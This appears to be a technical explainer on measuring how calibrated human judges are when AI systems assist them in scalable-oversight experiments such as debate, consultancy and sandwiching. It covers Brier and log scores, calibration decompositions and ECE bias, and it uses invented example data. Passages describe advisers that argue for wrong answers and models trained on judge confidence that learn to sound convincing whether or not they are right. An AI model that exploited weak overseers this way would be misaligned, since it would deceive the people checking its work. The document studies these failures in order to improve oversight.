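# Measuring calibration and confident error among AI-assisted human judges

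## Judges, assistance and stated confidence

An AI-assisted judge is a person who decides, with help from an AI system, whether an answer or claim is right. Researchers study such judges because people now ask AI systems questions that they could not answer, and often could not check, on their own. This research area is called scalable oversight. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) describes it as the problem of supervising systems that may outperform us on most of the skills a task requires. Experiments in this area usually report how often the judges are right. Many also record how confident the judges are, which lets researchers check whether the help leaves people more certain of their mistakes.

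### The basic experiment

The experimenter gives a question with a known answer to a person, the judge, who does not know it. The judge reads the question, gets help from an AI and chooses an answer, called the verdict. The judge also attaches a probability or a rating to the verdict, called the stated confidence. The experimenter then checks the verdict against an answer key that the judge could not see. In real oversight nobody has the key, and an overseer who had one would not need the AI. The experiment uses a question with a known answer so that the experimenter can count the judge's mistakes.

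Researchers have several ways to make sure that the judge lacks the relevant knowledge. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, used questions about long science fiction stories and kept the stories from the judges. Bowman and colleagues gave people five minutes with a story of about 5,000 words, which is too little time to read it through, and in a separate task set them specialised exam questions. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, chose medicine, contract law, the law of evidence and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. The choice affects where the judge's confidence comes from. A judge who has never seen a story has almost nothing to go on before the AI helps, so nearly all the confidence in the final verdict must come from the session with the AI. Someone who faces a legal question already has hunches and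 half-remembered facts, and may be sure of a wrong answer before the session starts.

Experimenters ask for confidence in different forms, and the wording and scale can affect the answers. Michael and colleagues had judges divide 100 percent between two possible answers. Bowman and colleagues used a five-step scale. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) used a slider from 0 to 100 percent in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*

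### Debate, consultancy and open consultancy

A protocol is the set of rules for who speaks to the judge and which answer they argue for. Suppose the judge hasn't read a story and must decide whether its captain abandoned his ship because of an illness or a mutiny. The correct answer is illness.

In debate, two experts or AIs argue for opposing answers before the judge. One quotes passages that point to illness, the other quotes passages that point to mutiny, and the judge picks a side. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed the idea in 2018. As Michael and colleagues explain it, a debater who faces an equally capable opponent cannot get away with a claim that the opponent can convincingly refute. Training AI systems to win debates should therefore push them towards the truth, provided that lying is harder than refuting a lie. Only experiments can show whether that condition holds with human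 judges.

In consultancy, a single adviser with no opponent argues for an assigned answer that is wrong half the time. A coin toss might assign the adviser the mutiny, which it would then defend while the judge questions it. Michael and colleagues designed this as a worst case of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common method in which people score or rank a model's outputs and the model is trained to produce outputs that score well. If people cannot tell true outputs from false ones, the model learns to sound truthful whether or not it is. Consultancy makes the dishonest case explicit by instructing the adviser to argue for a wrong answer.

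In open consultancy the adviser chooses which answer to argue for. It might read the story, conclude that the captain was ill and make the case for illness. This is closer to ordinary use, where a user typically reviews one model's answer (*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, 2026). The term comes from Fabien Roger's post *Open consultancy* (2024), which describes a training scheme in which an untrusted AI picks one side of a two-sided question and writes a justification. A non-expert reads the AI's choice and justification and estimates how likely that side is to be correct, and the AI receives that estimate as its reward. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, use the term more broadly for any set-up in which the adviser chooses its side, with or without the training. Recchia and colleagues do the same.

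Roger's case for the scheme is that if true answers are easier to defend than false ones, an AI can be most convincing by choosing the true one, even if it would otherwise mislead. A commenter under the post objected that nothing guarantees this when the judge hears only one side. The commenter could write a plausible argument that the square root of three is rational and another that it is irrational, and a non-expert who saw only one of them might accept it. Debate would at least make the judge compare the two arguments. The objection matters for confidence because a judge who has heard one good argument and no reply has little reason to feel unsure.

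In the same discussion, one of the researchers who had used the coin toss in ordinary consultancy explained its purpose. If judges know that an adviser is right 90 percent of the time, they can reach 90 percent accuracy by agreeing with everything it tells them, without supervising it at all. An adviser who is wrong half the time prevents this, and makes consultancy comparable to debate, since the judge starts with even odds in both. But the coin toss also makes consultancy less realistic, because people who consult an AI model usually believe that it is right more often than not. Recchia and colleagues chose open consultancy because they wanted to study judges who hold that belief.

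### Sandwiching

Researchers can test any of these protocols within a broader experimental design called sandwiching, which Ajeya Cotra (2021) set out in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*. The experimenter picks a task on which a model is more capable than one group of people and less capable than another, and looks for ways to help the less capable group reproduce the judgements of the more capable one. For example, people without medical training try to get sound medical advice from a language model, with no access to doctors or medical literature, and doctors assess the advice at the end.

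In the version that Bowman and colleagues describe, the model has most of the necessary knowledge but does not reliably use it well when asked straightforwardly. The non-experts mean well but lack some of that knowledge, and may use any technique they like on the model. They aim to perform the task reliably and to build "justified confidence" that they are doing so. The experts stay out until the non-experts have finished. In their own experiment, Bowman and colleagues simplified the design by replacing the experts with a stored answer key and limiting participants to chatting with the model.

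### Why accuracy is not enough

Accuracy is the share of verdicts that are right. A wrong verdict lowers accuracy by the same amount whether the judge was guessing or confident, although people who act on verdicts treat these errors differently.

Confidence matters most clearly when an overseer without an answer key has to decide when the evidence is good enough, because the overseer has mainly a sense of certainty to go by. In the full sandwiching design, the non-experts keep adjusting the model until they are convinced that it performs well. If their confidence is misplaced, they stop too early, and in real use no expert would tell them so afterwards.

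Confidence can also determine who looks at a question next. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) examines a system that sends human raters the items on which the AI is less confident. An organisation can apply the same rule to its human judges and send their uncertain verdicts to a second reviewer. The reviewer may then catch a hesitant judge's errors, but will not see the errors of a judge who is certain. Confident errors can also sway a group's answer. Bowman and colleagues gave more weight to confident participants when combining their answers, and under that method one person who is certain of a wrong answer can outweigh two who lean towards the right one.

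Some researchers study protocols chiefly as a source of training rewards. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) evaluates debate in this role and only secondarily as a help to people. If the reward depends only on the verdict, a wrong answer that the judge barely accepts earns as much as one that the judge is sure of. In Roger's scheme, the reward is instead the judge's stated likelihood, so a false answer rated at 95 percent earns far more than one rated at 55 percent, and the model learns to produce more answers that convince the judge. Michael and colleagues similarly gave debaters a score that rose with the judge's final probability for their side. Kenton and colleagues warn that if an adviser can persuade a weak judge of whatever the adviser already believes, training on those judgements will amplify the adviser's existing mistakes.

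One participant in the discussion of Roger's post was unconvinced that judges' calibration (the agreement between stated confidence and the share of verdicts that are right) matters as long as the yes-or-no answer is accurate. That is a fair position if nobody uses anything but the yes-or-no answer. But calibration matters once someone sets a threshold for acceptance, sends doubtful cases to a reviewer or sets a reward in proportion to the judge's belief. Roger adds in a footnote that it also matters in ordinary consultancy, where the judge never hears the other side and must be calibrated well enough to tell whether an argument is as convincing as a correct one would be.

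### Four possible results of assistance

Assistance can raise or lower judges' accuracy, and it can raise or lower their confidence in the verdicts they get wrong. That gives four combinations, leaving aside cases in which either does not change.

| | Less confidence in wrong verdicts | More confidence in wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| **Judges are right more often** | Fewer mistakes, and the judges doubt the ones that remain | Fewer mistakes, but the judges hold the ones that remain more firmly |
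| **Judges are right less often** | More mistakes, but with more doubt attached, so a reviewer may catch them | More mistakes, and the judges hold them more firmly |

The top left and bottom right cells are easy to interpret. In the bottom left cell, the experimenter can easily see the loss of accuracy, and people's added doubt limits the damage if someone acts on a wrong judgment. The top right cell is the troublesome one because people are right more often but also more confident when they are wrong. An experimenter who looks only at accuracy would count it as a success.

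AI assistance can make judges more accurate and still increase their confident errors, so its value depends on how people use the stated confidence. Suppose, for illustration, that people working alone get 60 of 100 questions right and give 4 of their 40 wrong verdicts with at least 90 percent confidence. With an AI, they get 75 right but give 15 of their 25 wrong verdicts with that much confidence. An organisation that accepts every verdict at or above 90 percent and has a specialist review the rest would let through 4 errors without the AI and 15 with it. An organisation that reviews nothing would clearly benefit from the AI, because its errors would fall from 40 to 25.

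An AI assistant could raise judges' accuracy and still make them more confident in their errors. If the assistant is usually right, judges who follow it answer more questions correctly. But if it writes just as fluently when it is wrong, a judge feels about as confident after a bad answer as after a good one, whereas the same person working alone might have known that they were guessing. The gain and the harm then fall on different questions, and an average over all of them does not show the two separately. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) therefore compares judges' accuracy separately on the questions that the AI answered correctly and on those it got wrong. Experimenters can split stated confidence in the same way.

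### Confidence, trust and the choice of comparison

Stated confidence is how sure a judge is of their own verdict on one question, which can differ from how much they trust the assistant. A judge who thinks poorly of an assistant may still be confident in a verdict because they can't rebut one of its arguments. Jones and colleagues measured both, asking participants for their confidence in each answer before and after the conversation and for ratings of the adviser in a survey at the end. They also write about people calibrating to an AI system, meaning that people rely on it as much as its accuracy warrants. A person could do that well and still assign poorly calibrated probabilities to their own verdicts.

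Movement towards the adviser's answer is another separate quantity. Suppose a judge starts out 70 percent sure of illness, the correct answer, and ends up 70 percent sure of mutiny after talking to an adviser who argues for it. The probability that the judge gives to the adviser's answer has risen from 30 to 70 percent, but the judge's confidence in their own verdict is still 70 percent, even though that verdict is now wrong. A study that reports only the shift towards the adviser therefore doesn't show how confident people are in their final wrong answers.

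Any claim that assistance raised confidence also needs a baseline. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked each person for an answer and a confidence rating, showed them a debate, and asked again. This design shows who changed their mind and in which direction, and it separates what people already believed from what the debate added. But people also had more time to think before their second answer, and that alone might have made some of them more confident. They may also be reluctant to drop an answer they have already committed to.

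An unassisted group avoids these problems if its members get the same questions and as much time as the assisted group. But it cannot show what any one assisted person would have answered without help, which matters more for confidence than for accuracy. Suppose an assistant corrects the mistakes people were unsure about but not the ones they were already certain of. Average confidence in the wrong verdicts would then be higher in the assisted group, although nobody had become more confident of anything. Ratings taken before and after assistance show whether the same person was already certain of their answer to the same question. Bowman and colleagues combined the two designs by having the same people answer one set of questions with the model and then a different set without it. A study that only compares debate with consultancy has neither kind of baseline. It can show that judges are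 more confidently wrong under one protocol than under the other, but not that either made them worse than they would have been alone.

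## Scoring rules and calibration curves

A scoring rule gives each verdict a number based on the judge's stated confidence and whether the verdict was right. The average over many verdicts reflects accuracy and confidence together. Meteorologists developed much of the theory. Jochen Bröcker notes in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) that they were scoring experts' subjective forecasts of rain long before computers produced forecasts. The same rules work for an AI-assisted judge if the event to predict is "this verdict is right" instead of "it will rain tomorrow".

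### The Brier score and the log score

Let c be the judge's stated confidence in the chosen answer, written as a fraction, and let y be 1 if the verdict is right and 0 if it is wrong. The Brier score of the verdict is (c − y)², and the Brier score of a group of judges is the average over all their verdicts. Lower scores are better. A verdict given at 90 percent confidence scores 0.01 if it is right and 0.81 if it is wrong. A judge who always says 50 percent scores 0.25 whether right or wrong, so 0.25 is a useful benchmark for questions with two answers.

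Brier, of the US Weather Bureau, introduced the score in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950). His version adds up the squared errors over every possible outcome. With two outcomes the errors are equal in size, so his version is exactly twice (c − y)². It runs from 0 to 2, and a forecaster who always says 50 percent scores 0.5. In his example, ten forecasts of rain or no rain score 0.19. A forecaster who had said 30 percent every time, which was how often it rained, would have scored 0.42. On the single-answer scale these scores are 0.095 and 0.21. Both versions are still in use, so anyone comparing scores from two papers has to check which one each paper reports.

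The log score is the logarithm of the probability the judge gave to the right answer. With two possible answers, that is log c for a right verdict and log (1 − c) for a wrong one. Higher scores are better, and the maximum is zero. With base-2 logarithms, the score is measured in bits, and a judge who says 50 percent scores −1 whether the verdict is right or wrong. Michael and colleagues ranked their human judges by this score, minus 0.05 for each extra round of debate the judge asked for.

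The two scores treat extreme confidence very differently. The table gives the penalties, with the log score's sign reversed so that larger numbers are worse in every column.

| Stated confidence | Brier, right verdict | Brier, wrong verdict | Log, right verdict (bits) | Log, wrong verdict (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 60% | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.74 | 1.32 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.15 | 3.32 |
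| 99% | 0.0001 | 0.98 | 0.01 | 6.64 |
| 100% | 0 | 1 | 0 | no limit |

Under the Brier score, a judge who is wrong at 99 percent confidence does only slightly worse than one who is wrong at 90 percent, but under the log score the penalty doubles. One wrong verdict at 100 percent makes a judge's average log score infinitely bad, regardless of their other verdicts. Experimenters who want to use the log score therefore have to prevent judges from reporting complete certainty or cap the recorded values. The penalty for a wrong verdict at the cap is 6.6 bits if the cap is 99 percent and about 10 bits if it is 99.9 percent.

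When a question has more than two possible answers, the judge's confidence in the chosen answer is enough to compute (c − y)², but not the log score of a wrong verdict, which depends on the probability the judge gave to the right answer.

### Why both scores reward honest confidence

Brier worried that forecasters would adjust their forecasts to suit the grading system, which he called "hedging" or "playing the system". He wanted a score that gave them no reason to. Statisticians now call a score proper if forecasters get the best expected score by stating their true belief, and strictly proper if every other statement gives a worse one. The standard treatment is Gneiting and Raftery's *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (2005 report, 2007 journal article). *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) traces the general theory to work by McCarthy in 1956 and to the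 1970s, when researchers applied it in meteorology, economics and psychology.

The proof for the Brier score takes one line. Suppose the judge believes that the verdict has probability p of being right, and states c. By the judge's own lights the expected score is

p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c² = (c − p)² + p(1 − p).

The judge cannot change p(1 − p) by stating a different confidence c. Only (c − p)² depends on c, and it is smallest when c equals p.

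The expected log score is p log c + (1 − p) log (1 − c). With natural logarithms, its slope with respect to c is p/c − (1 − p)/(1 − c). The slope is positive when c is below p, zero when they are equal and negative when c is above p, so the expected score is highest when the judge reports their true belief, c = p. Changing the base of the logarithm only rescales the score.

A judge who is 70 percent sure has an expected Brier score of 0.21 if they report 70 percent and 0.25 if they report 90 percent. Lower Brier scores are better, and always reporting 50 percent would also score 0.25. The log score (base 2, higher is better) penalizes the exaggeration more. Its expected value falls from −0.88 to −1.10, which is worse than the −1 the judge would get for reporting 50 percent.

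Some natural-looking alternatives fail this test. For example, an experimenter might pay judges an amount equal to the probability they gave to the right answer. A judge who is 70 percent sure would expect to earn 0.58 by answering honestly and 0.70 by claiming complete certainty. Gneiting and Raftery call this rule the linear score and show that it is also improper for forecasts of continuous quantities. Accuracy, by contrast, is proper but not strictly proper. A judge graded on accuracy alone has no reason to pick the answer they find less likely, but also no reason to state 70 percent rather than 95.

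A proper score rewards judges for reporting what they believe, whether or not the belief is correct. If an assistant has persuaded a judge that a false answer is 95 percent likely, the judge expects to score best under either rule by reporting 95 percent. This is useful because the experimenter wants to record the mistaken belief. But the incentive works only if judges care about their average score. Michael and colleagues paid their judges by the hour regardless of score and relied on a leaderboard to motivate them.

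### A constructed data set

The following numbers are invented to show how the measures behave when assistance makes judges both more accurate and overconfident. Each group gives 100 verdicts on two-answer questions, and the judges use only two confidence levels.

| Constructed data | Unassisted | Assisted |
|---|---|---|
| Verdicts at 60% confidence | 80, of which 48 right | 20, of which 12 right |
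| Verdicts at 90% confidence | 20, of which 18 right | 80, of which 64 right |
| Accuracy | 66% | 76% |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.210 | 0.184 |
| Log score, base 2 (higher is better) | −0.87 | −0.82 |
| Expected calibration error (lower is better) | 0 | 0.08 |

The unassisted judges are well calibrated. They are right on 60 percent of the verdicts they give with 60 percent confidence, and on 90 percent of those they give with 90 percent confidence. With the assistant, judges report 90 percent confidence four times as often, but they are right on only 80 percent of those verdicts, and the number of wrong verdicts at that level rises from 2 to 16.

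Even so, both proper scores improve. In the assisted group, the 76 right verdicts add 12 × 0.16 + 64 × 0.01 = 2.56 to the Brier total and the 24 wrong ones add 8 × 0.36 + 16 × 0.81 = 15.84, for a sum of 18.4, or 0.184 per verdict. The unassisted group has fewer wrong verdicts at 90 percent confidence but many more verdicts at 60 percent, and a right verdict at 60 percent adds 16 times as much to the total as one at 90.

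The Brier score penalizes overconfidence only lightly here. Suppose the assisted judges had said 99 percent instead of 90 on those 80 verdicts and had got 64 right. Their Brier score would be 0.205, still better than the unassisted 0.210. Their log score would fall to −1.27, well below the unassisted −0.87 and below that of a judge who says 50 percent every time. Two strictly proper scores can therefore lead to opposite conclusions about whether the assistant helped, because they penalize extreme mistakes differently.

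### Splitting the Brier score

Allan Murphy showed in 1973 that the Brier score is the sum of parts that measure different things. Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, gives a much shorter derivation than Murphy's. It compares the judges' stated confidence with two substitutes. One is the recalibrated confidence, which replaces each stated level with the share of verdicts that were actually right at that level. The other is a flat confidence equal to the group's overall accuracy. The Brier score then equals

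(score of stated − score of recalibrated) − (score of flat − score of recalibrated) + score of flat.

This is true of any three numbers, since the extra terms cancel. What makes it useful is that each difference has a simple form. Consider all the verdicts at one confidence level c, and let a be the share of them that are right. Their average Brier score is (c − a)² + a(1 − a), by the same algebra that proved properness. Recalibrating replaces c with a and removes (c − a)². Averaged over all verdicts, that saving is the calibration term, which meteorologists call reliability:

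calibration term = Σ (nₖ/n)(cₖ − aₖ)²,

where nₖ is the number of verdicts at level k and n is the total. It is zero for a perfectly calibrated group. The second difference works out as

resolution = Σ (nₖ/n)(aₖ − A)²,

where A is overall accuracy. Resolution is high when judges are right much more often at some confidence levels than at others, and zero when their confidence does not separate their better verdicts from their worse ones. The remaining part, the score of a flat confidence, is A(1 − A), and the usual name for it is uncertainty.

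| Constructed data | Calibration term | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unassisted | 0 | 0.0144 | 0.2244 | 0.2100 |
| Assisted | 0.0080 | 0.0064 | 0.1824 | 0.1840 |

The Brier score equals the calibration term minus resolution plus uncertainty. Assistance raised the calibration term by 0.008 and lowered resolution by 0.008, so both terms that depend on the judges' confidence got worse. The total still fell by 0.026 because uncertainty, which here depends only on accuracy, fell by 0.042. The whole improvement therefore came from judges being right more often. A lower Brier score does not show better calibration, though some studies of debate interpret it that way.

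The log score also hides the loss of calibration. Siegert credits Bröcker with proving that every proper score can be split up this way. In bits, and with the sign again reversed so that lower is better, the unassisted log score is 0 − 0.054 + 0.925 = 0.871 and the assisted one is 0.051 − 0.023 + 0.795 = 0.823. The loss of calibration counts for more than it does under the Brier score, but the gain in accuracy still outweighs it.

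The name "uncertainty" makes sense in meteorology, where this term depends only on how often it rains, which forecasters can't change. When the event is that a judge's own verdict is right, the term depends on how often the judge is right. Gneiting and Raftery warn that scores are directly comparable only if they refer to exactly the same set of situations, because otherwise a good score may only reflect easy cases. Two groups of judges can fail to meet this condition even when they answer identical questions, since whether a verdict is right depends on who gave it.

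An experimenter can avoid the problem by scoring the probability that judges give to one particular answer, say answer A, instead of their confidence in whichever answer they chose. Suppose A is correct on half the questions and the judges do equally well on both halves. Uncertainty is then 0.25 for both groups. The calibration terms stay at 0 and 0.008, and the total Brier scores don't change, but resolution now rises with assistance, from 0.040 to 0.074. The gain in accuracy now appears in the resolution term instead of the uncertainty term. Only the calibration term is the same under both ways of scoring, so readers need to know which event was scored to interpret a claim that assistance improved resolution.

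The decomposition also shows whether the stated confidence was worth collecting. In an earlier paper, *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013), Siegert calls a forecast useful if its resolution exceeds its calibration term, because it then beats a flat forecast, which gives the same probability every time. The assisted judges' confidence ratings don't meet that standard. They scored 0.1840, slightly worse than the 0.1824 the judges would have scored by giving 76 percent for every verdict. The unassisted judges' ratings do meet it, scoring 0.2100 against 0.2244 for the corresponding flat forecast.

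### Drawing a calibration curve

A calibration curve shows the calibration term graphically. The experimenter divides the confidence scale into bins and sorts the verdicts into them by stated confidence. For two-answer questions, the bins might run from 50 to 60 percent, 60 to 70, and so on up to 100, because a judge who picks the answer they think more likely must be at least 50 percent sure of it. The experimenter then plots one point for each bin, with the average stated confidence on the horizontal axis and the share of correct verdicts on the vertical axis. A diagonal line marks perfect calibration. Points below it show overconfidence, and points above it show underconfidence.

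In the constructed data, each group has two points. Both points for the unassisted judges lie on the diagonal, as does the assisted judges' point at 60 percent confidence. The assisted judges' point at 90 percent confidence lies below the diagonal, at 80 percent correct.

A reader also needs to know how many verdicts each point is based on, because a curve drawn without counts or error bars makes all its points look equally reliable. The assisted judges' 80 percent comes from 80 verdicts, and a range of two standard errors either side runs from about 71 to 89 percent, which ends just below the diagonal. The unassisted judges' 90 percent comes from only 20 verdicts, so the same range extends about 13 points either side.

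Brier drew up an early calibration table from 85 rain forecasts, grouped into five bins. When the forecasters gave rain a probability of 80 percent or more, it rained half the time. Rain was still more frequent when the forecast probability was higher, and he concluded that the forecasters should adjust their scale.

Expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the curve into one number. It is the average distance between the points and the diagonal, weighted by the number of verdicts in each bin:

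ECE = Σ (nₖ/n) |average confidence in bin k − share right in bin k|.

For the assisted judges, expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.2 × |0.60 − 0.60| + 0.8 × |0.90 − 0.80| = 0.08. ECE uses the same gaps as Murphy's calibration term but takes their absolute values instead of squaring them. It can therefore be read directly as an average gap of eight percentage points between the assisted judges' confidence and their accuracy.

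Bins need some care when judges report confidence on a slider, because few verdicts then share the same value. *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments* lists the need to round forecasts into bins as a limitation of Murphy's method. Siegert shows how much the result can depend on the method of estimation. For the same 27 yearly forecasts of European summer temperatures, he obtains a calibration term of 0.022 with five bins of equal width and 0.010 when he estimates the calibration curve with a smooth function. Many experiments with human judges have far more than 27 verdicts, but dividing them by protocol and confidence level can easily leave that few in a single bin.

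### What ECE leaves out

The absolute value in ECE removes the direction of the error. Judges who say 90 percent and are right 80 percent of the time have an ECE of 0.10, and so do judges who say 80 percent and are right 90 percent of the time. Only the first group is overconfident, which matters to anyone worried about confident mistakes. Average confidence minus accuracy shows the direction. For the assisted judges it is 84 − 76, or eight points of overconfidence. But in this average, overconfidence at the top of the scale can cancel underconfidence at the bottom. Reporting the signed gap separately for each bin avoids both problems.

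ECE also does not measure whether the judge knows anything. A judge who guesses on every question, states 50 percent confidence each time and is right half the time has an ECE of zero. *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues, 2026) explains why by defining calibration relative to a grouping of the cases. A predictor is calibrated for a grouping if, within each group, the confidence it gives to an answer equals the average probability of that answer. If all cases form a single group, a predictor can meet this definition by stating the overall frequency every time, which is 50 percent for two equally common answers. The paper calls this the weakest form of calibration. The strongest form requires the right probability for every case.

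Brier noted about his table that good agreement between forecast and observed frequencies does not show how useful the forecasts are, because that also depends on how often the forecaster uses the extreme categories. A protocol can therefore lower ECE by making judges avoid extreme probabilities. If a debate leaves everyone near 50 percent and right about half the time, ECE will be very low, but the Brier score will be about 0.25, which judges could get without the debate by answering 50 percent every time. ECE is not a proper score, so judges who knew they would be graded on it could do well by stating their usual accuracy on every question.

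The grouping matters in another way when the judges rely on an AI. Suppose an assistant answers 90 of 100 questions correctly, and a judge accepts every answer with 90 percent confidence. ECE is zero and the Brier score is 0.09, better than either group in the constructed data. But ECE is zero only because the judge's underconfidence of 10 percentage points on the 90 correct answers exactly offsets an overconfidence of 90 points on the ten wrong ones. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) describes a similar problem in machine learning, where errors on common and unusual inputs can offset each other inside one confidence bin. It reports a stricter measure that accounts for how unusual each input is and is never smaller than ordinary ECE.

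The judge in this example has still reported the correct confidence, because 90 percent is right for every answer if the judge cannot tell the ten bad ones from the ninety good ones. The judge's resolution is zero, and no adjustment of the confidence scale would raise it.

### ECE in small samples

A perfectly calibrated judge will almost never have a measured ECE of zero. If a judge gives 20 verdicts at 75 percent confidence and each has a 75 percent chance of being right, the expected number of right verdicts is 15, but the actual number will often be 13 or 17. ECE uses the absolute value of each deviation, so chance deviations add up instead of cancelling. *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (2019) gives this explanation and adds that how much chance inflates ECE can vary between predictors.

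Sampling noise inflates ECE substantially in a study with human judges. Suppose a perfectly calibrated judge gives 100 verdicts, 20 at each of 55, 65, 75, 85 and 95 percent confidence. The share of correct verdicts in each bin has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/20), where p is the confidence. The expected absolute deviation is about 0.8 times that, or roughly 0.09 in the 55 percent bin and 0.04 in the 95 percent bin, and it averages 0.07 over the five bins. An ECE of 0.07 in such a sample would therefore be no evidence of miscalibration. The inflation shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so halving it takes 400 verdicts.

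The expected inflation depends on the number of bins and on how the verdicts are distributed among them. The constructed data have only two confidence levels, 60 and 90. Perfectly calibrated judges with the assisted group's mix of the two would show an ECE of about 0.04 on average, half of the 0.08 in the table. With the unassisted group's mix, the average would be nearly 0.05. Real data would therefore be unlikely to produce the unassisted judges' ECE of exactly zero.

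Inflation affects assisted and unassisted judges differently when their accuracy differs. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) derives the bias for a version of ECE with squared gaps and finds that it shrinks as accuracy rises above 50 percent. It shrinks because a share near 90 percent varies less from sample to sample than a share near 60 percent. In a bin of 20 verdicts, a calibrated judge's chance deviation averages about 0.09 at 60 percent accuracy and 0.05 at 90 percent. So if assistance raises accuracy from 60 percent to 90 and both groups are perfectly calibrated, the assisted group will still tend to have the lower ECE, and a reader might credit the assistant with improving calibration when it improved only accuracy.

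*Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020) adds that the bias grows as the true error gets smaller. A badly overconfident group's ECE is roughly right, because chance moves its points up and down without crossing the diagonal. A well-calibrated group's ECE is too high, so the difference between the groups looks smaller than it is. The two biases can distort a comparison in opposite directions, and an experimenter cannot tell from the raw ECE values which is stronger.

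### Corrections

The most direct remedy is to estimate the inflation and subtract it. *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* estimates it by simulation. For each bin, the method repeatedly draws a share of right verdicts from a normal distribution centred on the observed share, with the spread expected for a bin of that size. It then computes ECE for each set of draws and estimates the inflation as the average of these values minus the observed ECE. *On the Usefulness of the Fit-on-the-Test View on Evaluating Calibration of Classifiers* (2022) replaces the random draws with an integral, which is faster.

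On the constructed data, this correction lowers the assisted judges' ECE from 0.08 to about 0.06. It also lowers the unassisted judges' ECE from 0 to about −0.05, although true calibration error cannot be negative. The 2025 review of calibration metrics notes that corrected estimates can fall slightly below zero but still recommends them for hypothesis tests, because tests based on the raw value reject well-calibrated predictors too often. In the simulations of *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, a corrected estimator that puts equal numbers of cases in each bin had the lowest bias for perfectly calibrated predictors, except for one method that did badly under realistic conditions. According to the paper, the choice between this estimator and its closest rival depends on the user's prior belief about how miscalibrated the predictor is.

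Murphy's terms need a similar correction. Ferro and Fricker (2012), in *A bias-corrected decomposition of the Brier score*, show that the usual formulas overestimate the calibration term, underestimate uncertainty, and can overestimate or underestimate resolution. They also prove that no fully unbiased decomposition exists. Their correction subtracts an estimate of the sampling noise in each bin. For a bin with n verdicts, of which r are right, it subtracts r(n − r)/(Nn(n − 1)) from the calibration term, where N is the total number of verdicts across all bins.

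Siegert tested these formulas on artificial forecasts whose true calibration term was 0.034. On average across 100 simulated samples of 250 forecasts each, the usual estimate was 0.0032 too high and the corrected one was 0.0012 too low.

For the assisted judges in the constructed data, the corrected terms are 0.0039 for calibration, 0.0041 for resolution and 0.1842 for uncertainty. Half of the original calibration term was the amount expected from noise alone. Resolution now slightly exceeds the calibration term, so the results no longer support the finding that a flat 76 percent would beat the judges' own ratings. The Brier score is still 0.184 because the corrections to its parts cancel. Brier and log scores avoid this bias because they are plain averages over verdicts, with no bins and no absolute values around group averages. A small study can report them without correction even when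 it has too few verdicts for a trustworthy ECE.

An experimenter can also test for miscalibration directly. If the assisted judges were right 90 percent of the time at 90 percent confidence, we would expect 72 of their 80 verdicts to be right, with a standard deviation of 2.7. They got 64 right, three standard deviations fewer, so chance is an unlikely explanation even though the ECE looks modest. This calculation assumes that the verdicts are independent. In most experiments they are not, because one person gives several verdicts and several people judge the same question, so the evidence is weaker than the same number of independent verdicts would provide. *T-Cal* (2022) develops formal tests of calibration for machine-learning models. For a set of image classifiers, it found no clear relation between a corrected calibration error and whether the models passed the test, so a small corrected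 value does not by itself show that a predictor is calibrated.

Statisticians have not settled on a best estimator of calibration error. *Inference on Optimal Policy Values and Other Irregular Functionals via Softmax Smoothing* (2025) cites a proof that, in general, no unbiased estimator of the absolute calibration error exists. This is because the absolute value function has a corner at zero, and a calibrated predictor's error is zero. The paper smooths the corner and derives confidence intervals that become valid as the sample grows.

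*V-ECE* (2026) instead estimates the calibration curve on one part of the data and measures the error on another. For the absolute calibration error, the curve only has to show whether judges are overconfident or underconfident at a given confidence level. It is most likely to get this wrong where judges are almost calibrated, and there the mistake barely affects the result. A poor estimate of the curve can only lower the measured error, whereas noise raises ordinary ECE. A study with 100 verdicts would have few for either purpose after the split, and its typical mistake would be to miss real overconfidence.

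## Measures that count confident mistakes

In the constructed data, the Brier and log scores both improved with assistance, while the number of wrong verdicts at 90 percent confidence rose from 2 to 16. An experimenter who cares about those verdicts can count them. A confident error is a wrong verdict given at or above a stated confidence threshold, which here is 90 percent unless noted otherwise. To compare groups or studies, the experimenter has to divide the count by a denominator, and the result depends heavily on which one they choose.

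| Constructed data, 90% threshold | Unassisted | Assisted |
|---|---|---|
| Confident errors per hundred verdicts | 2 of 100, or 2 | 16 of 100, or 16 |
| Error rate among confident verdicts | 2 of 20, or 10% | 16 of 80, or 20% |
| Confident share of errors | 2 of 34, or 6% | 16 of 24, or 67% |
| Mean confidence when wrong | 0.62 | 0.80 |

All four numbers get worse with assistance, but the first grows eightfold, the second only doubles and the third grows elevenfold.

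### What to divide by

The number of confident errors per hundred verdicts matters most to an organisation that acts on confident verdicts without checking them. Machine learning researchers use the same quantity to study classifiers that may decline to answer when their confidence is low. In *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024) call it the generalised risk, and call each accepted mistake a "silent" failure. The count's weakness is that it makes hesitant judges look good, because a group whose confidence never goes above 85 percent has no confident errors at this threshold, however often it is wrong.

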